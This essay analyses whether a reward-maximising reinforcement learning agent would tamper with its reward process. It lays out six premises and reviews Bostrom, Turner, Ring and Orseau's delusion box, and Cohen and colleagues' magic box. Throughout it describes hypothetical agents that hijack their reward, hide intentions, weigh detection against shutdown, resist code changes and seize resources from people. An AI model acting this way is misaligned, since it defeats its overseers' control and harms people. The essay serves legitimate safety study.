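# Would an agent that maximises discounted reward pursue reward at all costs? The argument and its premises

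## The argument, its terms and its six premises

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training machines by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning procedure adjusts the machine so that higher rewards become more common. Engineers have used these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. People have long worried that a capable enough machine of this kind would pursue the reward itself and not the work it was meant to measure. The machine would then take control of whatever supplies the reward and keep people away from it. The argument for this is short, and most versions combine several separate claims without distinguishing them.

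Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, considers a household robot that receives a reward each time a person presses a button. The person presses it whenever the robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin, and after some weeks the room is reliably clean. Turner supposes that the robot then works out where its reward comes from. It could go on tidying, or it could take the button. The person cannot tell from the robot's past behaviour whether it would prefer the clean room or the button, because cleaning the room has always led to button presses.

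### The terms

The robot is an agent, meaning that it repeatedly receives observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) write a policy as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. The robot's observations are camera images, and its actions are motor commands.

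The argument only works if we distinguish three things that people loosely call "reward". The reward signal is the number the robot receives at each step, whatever caused it. The reward function is the rule that turns information about a situation into a reward. Here it is the person's rule, "one for each piece of rubbish in the bin"; in many systems it is a computer program. The reward process is everything physical that produces the signal, including the person's eyes and judgement, the finger, the button and the wire. It also includes computer memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human rating and a program's output both end up in memory, where the training procedure reads them. If the robot leans on the button, the signal goes up, but the person's rule about rubbish doesn't change.

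The argument is about reward tampering, which is one way to earn reward that the person did not mean to give. A robot tampers when it changes the reward process, for example by pressing the button itself or overwriting the memory location. Holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the person's eyes is also tampering, because it corrupts what goes into the process. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where the robot finds an unintended solution but leaves the reward process alone, such as tipping out the bin and refilling it to collect a press for every piece.

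An agent that looks ahead needs some way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The standard way is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot receives a reward of 1 now, 0 at the next step, 1 at the step after that, and nothing more. Its return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81. A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the endless stream is worth only as much as ten immediate rewards. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. Since the future is uncertain, an agent compares plans by expected return, which is the average return over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

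With γ still at 0.9, if the robot's tidying earns a press at once and then one every fifth step, the return is 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + ..., or about 2.44. If the robot instead spends two steps walking to the button, earning nothing, and then holds it down for good at a reward of 1 per step, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, more than three times as much.

The formula has no term for the state of the carpet, or for the person's wishes or safety. These things affect G only if they change some later r. A pure maximiser of return would pursue reward "at all costs" in the sense that it would count any harm only as lost reward.

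### The six premises

Getting from that sum to a machine that fights people for its reward takes six premises.

- Premise 1 (choice): the agent itself picks its actions by their expected return. A past training process that made use of return is not enough.
- Premise 2 (representation): the agent has a model of its reward and of what produces it.
- Premise 3 (signal): the agent values the future signal however caused, and not the task the signal was meant to mark.
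- Premise 4 (access): the agent can find and carry out a way to control the reward process.
- Premise 5 (patience): the agent gives the future enough weight for taking and guarding control to be worth the cost.
- Premise 6 (conflict): securing the reward harms people, and they cannot stop it.

Premise 1 connects the arithmetic to behaviour. We can use the plans' values, 8.1 and 2.44, to predict what a robot will do only if the robot chooses between plans by comparing such values.

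A robot could choose actions by their predicted return and still not interfere with the button. It might predict only that putting rubbish in the bin leads to reward. It would then compare routes to the bin by their return and never consider the wire, because its forecasts don't include the wire. So the argument also needs Premise 2. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) includes the same condition, describing wireheading, in which an agent short-circuits its own reward, as a likely outcome once the agent's model of the world is sophisticated enough to include that possibility.

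Premise 3 says that the agent scores a possible future by predicting the reward signal it will receive. The premise is easy to overlook because Premises 1 and 2 seem to include it. Suppose the robot foresees a future in which the button is held down and the room is filthy. If it predicts the signal, it will score that future very high. If it instead applies the rule "one for each piece of rubbish in the bin" to the room it foresees, it will score that future at zero, whatever the signal would be. Both procedures can be called "choosing by expected return", but only the first gives the robot a reason to go for the button.

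An agent that satisfies those three premises would seize its reward process if it could. Premise 4 covers whether it can, which depends on its circumstances. The household robot only has to walk a few steps and use its arm. An agent whose reward process runs on a well-guarded computer has to be able to break in, and has to realise that breaking in is possible, perhaps without ever having tried.

Gaining control also involves delay and risk. The agent may have to spend a long time preparing, and someone may notice and switch it off, after which every later reward is zero. How much delay and risk is worth accepting depends on γ. With γ = 0, our robot would not even take the two unrewarded steps to the button. Premise 5 is that the agent is patient enough to accept the delay and risk it actually faces, which depend on the options available to it under Premise 4.

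An agent that already has its reward signal at the maximum still has reason to act, because it can make the signal last longer and put it at less risk. Bostrom compares it to an addict, who still acts to secure the next supply. An extra backup system would help a little, and so would more computing hardware to search for dangers the agent has not thought of. As long as more resources improve its prospects at all, the agent has a reason to acquire them, because it values nothing else that would count against doing so. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, in which the agent converts large parts of the world into equipment serving its goal. I think this step gives the argument most of its force, because it explains why the agent would keep expanding rather than merely stop working.

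> 

Premise 6 is that people want the robot back at work, or need the electricity and materials it is using, and that the agent is strong enough to get its way. Bostrom's version of the condition is that the agent has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can oppose it. The argument needs this premise because a machine that guards its own reward could be only a nuisance if it needed little and people could unplug it.

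If any of the six premises is false for a given agent, the argument fails for that agent, but the agent may still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gather power, because both would help it achieve that goal. A robot whose goal is to keep rooms clean might therefore resist being switched off too. This argument has different premises, so showing that a robot does not care about reward does not refute it.

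### Three meanings of "maximises return"

People often accept premise 1 without support because a similar-sounding sentence is true of reinforcement learning in general. The field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", a line Turner quotes as typical. But "maximise" can mean quite different things.

It can refer to what the training algorithm is designed to increase. The algorithm lets the network act, then uses the resulting rewards to adjust the network so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a search through possible policies for one with high expected reward. This description fits the procedure and the intentions of the engineers who chose it. But the search produces a network that converts images into motor commands, and that network need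 not contain anything about reward.

It can also refer to what the best possible policy would do. Given an environment, a reward signal and a discount factor, every policy has an expected return, so one can rank policies by it, as Bowling and colleagues do. This ranking is mathematical and holds whether or not anyone ever finds the top policy. If the button is within the robot's reach, the top policy presses it. Bengio and colleagues hold more generally that, under mild assumptions, the best policy tampers with the reward where the computer that stores it is part of the world the agent can affect. These claims describe an ideal solution to the robot's problem. The actual robot follows whatever policy its training produced, and if it has never touched the button, it has never been rewarded for touching it.

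It can also refer to what the agent itself aims at, the standard it uses to compare options. Premise 1 is a claim about this aim. The premise holds by construction for a few agents, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, which is a formula for picking the action with the highest expected reward. For a trained network, we have to investigate whether it holds.

It is easy to slide from one meaning of "maximises" to the next. Suppose someone argues that reinforcement learning maximises return, that the robot is a product of reinforcement learning, and that the robot therefore maximises return and, if clever enough, will do so by the best available means. The first claim is about a training procedure, the conclusion is about an agent's aims, and the last clause brings in the best possible policy. Read quickly, each step looks like a restatement of the one before, and Premise 1 seems true by definition.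 Similarly, a football academy that keeps the children who score the most goals is selecting for goals, but it does not follow that any child is thinking about the academy's statistics, still less that a clever child would break into the office to change them. Some might, but we would need to know something about the child to tell.

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" does not fill the gap. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some received number. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this holds. Some reward function and some discount (which may vary from step to step) express an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice, plus a fifth about how delay affects the strength of a preference. So, given a goal that meets these conditions, one can write down a reward that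 captures it. Premise 1, applied to a trained agent, requires the reverse inference, from the reward someone supplied to the goal the agent ended up with. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case, like that of the robot and its owner, in which the preferences belong to a designer who sends a learning signal to an agent that need not share them.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, guesses at how the looser way of talking took hold. In this account, control engineers in the 1950s spoke, reasonably, of minimising cost. By the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers were writing that the agent's purpose is to maximise reward, and Bostrom took the phrase from them. Turner supports the claim about the 1990s with a line from a 1996 text by Michael Littman and offers the rest as conjecture. The history seems plausible to me, but it does not settle whether the phrase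 is true of some agents.

### A test: reward without the task, or the task without reward

Reward and task completion go together in training, so they have to be separated to find out which one an agent aims at. The test, from Turner's 2022 essay, is to offer the agent a choice between getting the reward with the task undone and doing the task for no reward. The robot would choose between a dirty room with the button pressed and a clean room with the button disconnected. A reward maximiser is an agent that reliably chooses the reward.

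A robot that tidies while a person presses the button gets both tidiness and reward, so its ordinary good behaviour is no evidence of which one it is after. A robot that grabs the button isn't necessarily after reward either. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, that a robot devoted to tidiness might well want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change what the robot cares about. To tell the two apart, one has to see whether the robot, once it has the button, holds it down or locks it in a drawer and goes back to the rubbish.

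The argument also requires the agent to choose reward "reliably", which means it must keep choosing reward as the stakes rise. Turner suspects that most people, unless really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But he also thinks that people usually care about such rewards only weakly, among many other things. An agent can prefer reward when little else is at stake and still give it up to get something else it values.

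The test in Turner's definition depends only on an agent's choices, so an agent can count as a reward maximiser without explicitly representing reward. Such an agent might choose reward in every familiar situation but never plan an attack on the reward process, because it has no concept of that process. Evidence for Premise 2 therefore has to come from something other than this test.

### Who made the argument

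The best-known statement of the argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a list of goals that sound safe but go wrong when a superintelligent machine achieves them to the letter. One of these goals is "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal", where the integral is the continuous-time version of G. Bostrom predicts that the machine will short-circuit the reward pathway and clamp the signal to its maximum. A trainer can steer such a machine by linking reward to good behaviour, but only until the machine is strong enough to take over the reward mechanism.

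The passage is a thought experiment about a machine that has this goal. Reward is the only thing of final value to the machine "by assumption", in Bostrom's words, which grants Premises 1 and 3 from the start. Bostrom mentions the discount but never says how steep it is, and so does not examine Premise 5. A later chapter, on how machines might acquire values, discusses reinforcement learning as engineers practise it. There Bostrom says only that, "insofar as" such an agent can be described as having a final goal, that goal is to maximise future reward. Bostrom is less careful elsewhere in the book, and Turner quotes a passage that states Premise 1 as a fact about the field, saying that the methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal".

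Yudkowsky (2022) considers the question from the perspective of the people giving the reward in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. A high reward signal does not prove that the machine did something good, because the machine can also get one by deceiving the human raters or replacing them with something else that sends the same signal. He concludes that a sufficiently powerful machine optimising that signal would kill everyone in a surprise attack and have "control of your reward button forever after".

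This claim is conditional, and Yudkowsky doubts the condition. In another item on the same list, he denies that training hard on an exact target creates a representation of that target inside the machine for it to pursue. He therefore does not assert Premise 1 of trained systems. He argues that successfully instilling the target would be fatal, so this approach offers nothing safe to aim for.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent version of the argument and apply it to the kind of agent that AI companies are now trying to build. A trained agent that understands how its training worked would see that every past success ended with a high value in a memory location. Writing to that location directly would give it the maximum reward at every step, even when no one had asked it to do anything. People might notice and switch it off, so it would hide its intentions until it had a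 workable plan for taking over. Afterwards it would still need electricity and spare parts, and so might need to control much of the economy. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI may not yet have the intelligence or the means to overpower humanity, but they think it dangerous to count on that lasting.

This account spells out Premises 2 to 6 in more detail than Bostrom or Yudkowsky did, but it gives much less detail on Premise 1. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a search over policies, then write that a trained agent "continues trying to act so as to maximize" the rewards it anticipates. "Continues" implies that the agent was already trying to maximize reward, but a search that favours high-reward policies does not by itself show that the policy it finds was ever trying to get reward.

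## An agent defined as a reward maximiser: the delusion box

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the theoretical agent for which Premise 1 is true by definition. It has unlimited computing power to work out which action has the highest expected future reward, so no real computer could run it. Theorists can still reason about what it would do, and its behaviour shows how much of the argument follows if Premises 1 to 3 are true.

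### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know the environment's rules, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards.

AIXI favours simple explanations by giving each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. AIXI discards any program whose output differs from what AIXI has received. If AIXI controlled the household robot, the rules "one press for each piece of rubbish in the bin" and "one press for each piece until Friday, then none" would both fit everything it had seen by Thursday, but the first would get more weight because it takes fewer bits to write down.

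AIXI values an action by working out what each remaining program predicts would follow, adding up the predicted rewards, and averaging the totals using the programs' weights. It assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. Because later rewards count, AIXI will sometimes try an action just to find out which programs are wrong.

This rule for choosing actions is Premise 1. The rule also contains Premise 3, because AIXI adds up the reward numbers in its incoming messages, and nothing in the calculation refers to what those numbers were supposed to mark. Premise 2 becomes true as AIXI gains experience. AIXI starts with no particular belief about buttons or wires, but the programs that remain consistent with its experience amount to a model of how its reward comes about.

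*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what theories of rational agents leave out, applies the reward-button argument to AIXI and then considers a stronger safeguard, in which AIXI's programmers could replace the button with a clever sealed device that issues the rewards and punishes any attempt to alter it. According to the survey, an agent that understood the device would still have a reason to take control of it.

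### The delusion box

Such stories rely on our picturing a button and a way to reach it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau instead used a formal model to ask which kinds of ideal agent would cheat. They split the world into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a "delusion box", which every message passes through on its way to the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a short program to the box, which runs the program on the incoming message before the agent gets it. At the start, the box leaves every message unchanged.

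In the household robot's case, the box would be a device on the cable from the reward button, and the robot could set the device to any number. With the box, Premise 4 holds automatically, because using the box takes no walking or fighting, and Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program in the box, so nothing in that environment can react to it.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that are built like AIXI but maximise different quantities. The reward agent maximises the sum of its reward signal, a number between 0 and 1 at each step. It programs the delusion box to replace that number with 1 and leave the rest of the message unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

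A second agent has a goal instead of a reward, and scores 1 only once, when it achieves the goal. But the agent judges success from its observations alone, so it can program the box to show it the observations that would count as success. Each step of delay halves the value of succeeding, which makes the box more attractive because faking success is usually quicker. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, if the agent could fake success with three observations but would need ten actions to actually achieve the goal, it would use the box as soon as it put the chance that the box existed above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

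The prediction agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. Real environments are complicated and cause mistakes, so the agent has the box produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. This requires blocking out the real observations. The goal agent must also do this, but the reward agent need not.

Only the knowledge agent does not settle into using the box. It aims to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, which requires inputs that are inconsistent with some of them. A message that the agent wrote for itself rules out nothing about the inner environment. By using the box, the agent could at best narrow the candidates to all the environments that contain a box, and it could then rule out no more. It does better by observing the world without the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that knows its environment, and they expect the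 learning version to behave similarly.

The goal agent is evidence that reward itself does not cause the problem. Three of the four agents are scored on inputs they can rewrite, and all three rewrite them. An agent that instead applies a stored reward function to the events it predicts would not gain by faking a message, so the result does not apply to it.

### When the reward agent uses the box

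The reward agent does not know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau work out how confident it must be that the box exists before it will certainly use it. Let P(box) be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but the agent does not use it. We can scale the values so that a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1.

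If the agent tries the box and the box is real, it gets 1. If the box is not real, the worst it can get is 0. So trying the box is worth at least

P(box) × 1 + (1 − P(box)) × 0 = P(box).

If the agent does not try the box, it gets r̄ in a world with a box. In a world without one, the best it can get is 1. So leaving the box alone is worth at most

P(box) × r̄ + (1 − P(box)) × 1 = 1 − P(box) × (1 − r̄).

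The agent is sure to use the box once the first value exceeds the second. Moving the P(box) terms to one side gives P(box) × (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that earns half the maximum reward from honest work has r̄ = 0.5, and it will use the box by the time P(box) passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If honest work brings in 90% of the maximum, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The more reward the agent gets from honest work, the less it gains from cheating, so P(box) must be higher to guarantee that it will cheat. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r̄ is below 1, so an agent that became certain of the box would then use it.

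These figures are upper limits on how long the agent would go without trying the box, because the derivation compares the worst possible result of trying it with the best possible result of not trying it. For example, an agent with r̄ = 0.5 might also earn 0.5 in a world without a box, and lose a tenth of that by trying to use one there. Trying is then worth P(box) + (1 − P(box)) × 0.45 and not trying is worth 0.5, so the agent would try the box once P(box) exceeded about 0.09.

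The more questionable assumptions are in the set-up. The agent can use the box at once, without giving anything up or risking punishment. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(box) to be as high as the argument needs. They do not show how the agent would come to believe in the box. That question motivates a later thought experiment, the magic box. They call their results "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have the rigour of theorems and proofs.

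### Why discounting makes no difference here

Ring and Orseau's reward agent counts every reward within a fixed number of future steps equally and ignores later rewards, rather than discounting in the usual way. They add that their discussion also holds for other computable ways of weighting the future. This is because the box gives a reward of 1 at every step and earning reward without the box gives r̄ on average, so the same weights multiply both sides of the comparison.

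The household robot shows how the delay in reaching the reward affects whether an agent cheats. With γ = 0.9, walking two steps to the button was worth 8.1 and tidying was worth 2.44. With γ = 0.5, the walk is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and tidying is worth about 1.03, so the robot keeps tidying. If we give this less patient robot a delusion box, which needs no walk, cheating is worth 2 and tidying is still worth about 1.03, so it cheats even though γ hasn't changed.

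So the delusion box cannot test Premise 5, because the agent gives up nothing by using it. It does not test Premise 6 either, since an agent that has set its own reward to 1 and faces no threat has no reason to do anything else. Its builders lose its work, but it has no reason to act against them.

### An agent with something to lose

AIXI acts on its environment and receives messages from it, but is not part of it. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic". Nothing that happens in the world can damage AIXI's reasoning, and Ring and Orseau point out that agents of this kind have nothing to lose by using the box. They therefore moved the agent's code into the inner environment, which could now read and rewrite it, although an imaginary, infinitely fast machine outside the environment still ran the code. The agent could now "die", in the sense that a change to its code could stop it from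 maximising anything.

For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. They argued that, under certain conditions, the best possible reward agent would act exactly like the best possible survival agent.

The intact reward agent always sets the box to produce a reward of 1. If something alters its code, it becomes a "simpleton", a program that does the same thing at every step and sets the box to produce 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 at exactly the steps when its code is intact. The reward agent and the survival agent have the same score at every step and look equally far ahead, so they rank all plans the same way.

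The argument needs three conditions. The agent must know its environment completely, so the argument covers an ideal agent that has finished learning. Its code must have only two possible forms, the original and the simpleton. And the part of the message that carries information must have room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so that the agent can fake its reward and still see any danger coming. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion applies more generally, and that a learning agent would behave the same way in the limit, but they offer this as a reasonable assumption.

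The argument depends heavily on the condition about the simpleton. Suppose people offered to replace the agent's code with a harmless program that kept the box set to 1 for ever and did nothing else. The survival agent would resist, because its code would change. The reward agent would not object, because it would predict the same rewards either way. The two agents would respond differently to any change in their code that left their rewards the same. People might therefore be able to make a deal with a reward maximiser that a survival agent would refuse.

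Survival is also a weaker aim than conquest. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it will never take that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless. Such an agent could settle into a timid routine. The goal agent also needs a safe place to use its box, and they list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to be safe. Only eliminating threats clearly amounts to the conflict in Premise 6. Which option is best would depend on people's strength or plans, but the model contains no people. Bostrom's further step, from guarding the reward to absorbing the world's resources, holds only if more resources keep making the agent safer.

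The knowledge agent also protects its code, because it needs that code intact to keep choosing its actions intelligently. But keeping the code intact is not enough to give it a high score, so it does not become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for general AI. It would do what its designers specified, but that would not make it safe, because its score counts only what it learns. It would have no more reason than the reward agent to avoid harming people.

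### Whether ideal agents tell us about trained ones

Turner accepts the conclusion about AIXI, writing in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant, which would leave it nothing to gain. But he argues that this has no practical relevance because, as far as he knows, real systems do not approach AIXI as reinforcement learning makes them more capable.

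Some learning methods are guaranteed to reach the best possible policy. One is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes each value back to the situations that lead to it. The value of a huge reward anywhere eventually spreads to the agent's current situation. Turner points out that a person who learned like this would have to cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. People don't do this, and he argues that the guarantee fails for any real agent in a complicated world, because it requires trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy the agent.

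Ring and Orseau's reward agent recalculates the best action from its current beliefs at every step, so becoming convinced that the box exists is enough to make it seek the box, even if it has never tried it. A trained network does no such calculation unless training happened to produce one. It can come to represent the fact that a button controls its reward and still keep putting rubbish in the bin.

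Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this line of thought in the discussion of Turner's later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Kosoy reads Bostrom as describing a system that keeps learning while in use and chooses actions for their long-term consequences. Whatever today's chatbots are like, Kosoy argues, people will have reasons to build such systems, for example to defend against other dangerous AI. Kosoy accepts that deep learning will often fail to find the best policy for the reward, but notes that engineers design these algorithms to increase reward. If a design would be unsafe even with perfect learning, Kosoy thinks flaws in the learning are very unlikely to make it safe while leaving it highly capable.

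Another participant in the discussion answered that errors can sometimes cancel out. Suppose an agent could get the maximum reward by hacking its own memory, but would almost never find the necessary steps by chance. By the time it is clever enough to plan them, it may already have other aims, and it may avoid the hack for the same reason that many people avoid addictive drugs. It would then never carry out the hack, so training would never reinforce it. The participant offered this scenario only to show that such a cancellation is possible, and did not claim it was beyond objection.

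One of Kosoy's two answers was that learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and that "certain bits of the input" is a much simpler target than human preferences. This would directly support Premise 3 in trained agents, but it fits AIXI better than it fits the robot, because AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, while the robot's network receives camera images and the reward goes to the training procedure. The alternative to reward is also much simpler than human preferences as a whole, because a robot could just aim to get rubbish into the bin, which it must be able to recognise anyway.

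Kosoy also answered that some equally bad failure will probably occur even if the agent never seizes its reward, just as a rocket aimed at the Moon with a faulty navigation system is unlikely to land on Mars instead. This is a good reason to distrust any design that would be dangerous under ideal learning. But the rocket still misses the Moon, and an agent that learns imperfectly from reward could likewise be dangerous because of some other aim and never try to control its reward. Kosoy's point about safety therefore gives us little reason to expect a trained agent to behave as AIXI would.

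## An agent that must learn where reward comes from: the magic box

Ring and Orseau left open how an agent could come to believe, from ordinary experience, that it can control its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) take up this question in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*). Their paper is the most explicit published version of the argument because it states the assumptions the argument needs. Bengio and colleagues cite it for their claim that the best policy tampers with its reward under mild assumptions, so it matters how mild those assumptions are.

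### Two explanations for the same rewards

Suppose a magic box always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Engineers point a camera at the box. A program reads the number in the picture and passes it to an agent as its reward. Like AIXI, the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to higher rewards.

The thought experiment uses a magic box to rule out a badly chosen reward as the cause of the outcome. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that people could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. Here the reward function is perfect, and the problem comes from the reward process, because the number has to reach the agent through physical equipment.

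After a while the agent has a record of its rewards. When the box displayed 0.58, the camera saw 0.58 and the agent received 0.58. When the box went up to 0.61, so did the other two numbers. The agent can explain this record in at least two ways:

- The box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- The camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Both hypotheses fit every entry in the record. More experience of the same kind will not help the agent choose between them, because the box and the camera have always given the same number. The agent could also consider the hypotheses that the reward equals the number in the wire behind the camera or the number in a memory cell, which fit the record too.

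The agent can separate the box hypothesis from the camera hypothesis by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent has written a 1 on the paper. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the box hypothesis.

The test could have had only one result, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera and so can never match the box while the camera records something else. Cohen and colleagues therefore write that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself the goal. An agent that runs the test will always learn that it can get reward without improving the world.

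People might try to teach the agent otherwise by holding up sheets of paper themselves during training and pressing a button each time to signal that this reward does not count. In the interview, Cohen replies that the agent can revise the camera hypothesis so that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The revised hypothesis fits the new data as well, but it is more complicated than before, while the box hypothesis has stayed the same. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough complications of this kind could make an agent ignore the camera hypothesis altogether.

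### The six assumptions

The essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022) defends the paper and goes through its six assumptions one at a time. This table puts them in plain words and matches them to the premises.

| Assumption | Step it carries | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis. | 2 (representation) |
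| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | It runs a test whenever the test is worth the cost. | 1 (choice) |
| 3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. | It takes the hypothesis seriously enough to test it. | 2 and 3 (signal) |
| 4. A test is possible and costs little. | It learns that reward follows the camera. | 3 and 5 (patience) |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with enough options can probably manage it. | Some plan gives the agent lasting control of the camera. | 4 (access) |
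| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win. | People fail to stop it. | 6 (conflict) |

The paper supports Assumption 1 with the example of an agent that treats a depressed patient through conversation. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at working out what caused the depression and what might relieve it.

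Assumption 3 requires only that the agent not dismiss the camera hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The agent need not favour it. Cohen compares such a dismissal to dogmatism, which tends to make people less competent in general. Assumption 5 places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the agent could not gain control.

The list has no separate assumption about patience, because the argument is about agents that plan for the long term. It also has no assumption that the agent's plans would harm people. That claim depends on a further argument about energy.

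Premise 3 is the hardest to classify. It was true by definition for Ring and Orseau's reward agent, whereas the magic-box agent seems to discover it by experiment. But the paper test shows only what causes the reward. To get from "my reward follows the camera" to "I should control the camera", the agent must already base its goal on the rewards it receives. Cohen and colleagues build this into their agent, whose observations "inform it about its goal". The six assumptions, as worded, don't include the claim that a real agent would work this way.

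### When the test is worth its cost

Whether the agent runs the test depends on how likely it thinks the camera hypothesis is, how much reward it would gain if the hypothesis is true, how much it would lose by running the test, and how heavily it discounts future reward. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and the box displays 0.6, which the agent sees no way to raise soon. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can get 1 at every step instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4 per step. Running the test would lose the agent 1 unit of reward, perhaps because it has to neglect its work to set the test up.

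If the gain starts one step after the test, its expected value is

0.1 × 0.4 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + ...) = 0.04 × γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this is 0.04 × 99 = 3.96, well above the 1 unit of reward the agent loses by testing, so it runs the test. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.04 × 9 = 0.36, so the agent doesn't. The decision changes at γ = 25/26, or about 0.96, an effective horizon of 26 steps.

A patient agent will test the camera hypothesis even if it thinks the hypothesis is unlikely. With γ = 0.99, it will run the test if it gives the hypothesis a probability above about 2.5%, compared with about 28% for γ = 0.9. The amount of reward the agent gives up to run the test also makes a large difference. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, even the agent with γ = 0.9 would run the test. Cohen relies on this point to defend Assumption 4. Denying that a test with such a small loss exists requires a claim about everything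 the agent could do, and a brilliant agent would probably find one.

But people who see an AI holding a piece of paper in front of its own camera might switch it off, and the agent would then lose all its later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the agent expects 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 from carrying on without a test. If it runs the test and nobody reacts, it expects 0.64 × 99 − 1 = 62.36. A 5% chance of being switched off lowers this to about 59.2, so the test is no longer worthwhile.

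More patience does little to change this, because a more patient agent also has more to lose. If the chance of shutdown exceeds 6.25%, the test is not worth running at any discount factor. Assumption 4 therefore requires a test that not only takes little time or effort, but that people also would not notice or would not mind.

The calculation also assumes that once the agent knows the camera matters, it can control the camera without difficulty. In practice, people would take the paper away, and the agent would have to find a way to stop them.

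### From the camera to the world's energy

The host of the Hear This Idea interview suggested that the agent could seal itself off and show its camera pieces of paper. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's infrastructure profusion. If the agent can raise its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, Cohen expects it to take whatever actions do so.

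Cohen and Hutter make the same argument in The Conversation, where they list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as dangers to the camera. They write that more energy can always reduce the risk, so the agent would compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". People need some of that energy to grow food. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, notes that this conclusion depends on two assumptions. Assumptions 5 and 6 are that the agent can gain such power and would win the contest for it.

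Even with both assumptions, the agent might not use every joule, because it would keep expanding only while each expansion removed more risk than it added. Reducing a risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ removes a danger of nine in ten million. If the project that achieved this had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong and the agent losing its camera, the agent would do better not to attempt it. When the host of the interview asked why the agent would not go further and rewrite its own code, Cohen answered that an agent almost certain of its reward has good reason to avoid things nobody has tried before. This reasoning should also count against untried engineering projects on the scale of a planet.

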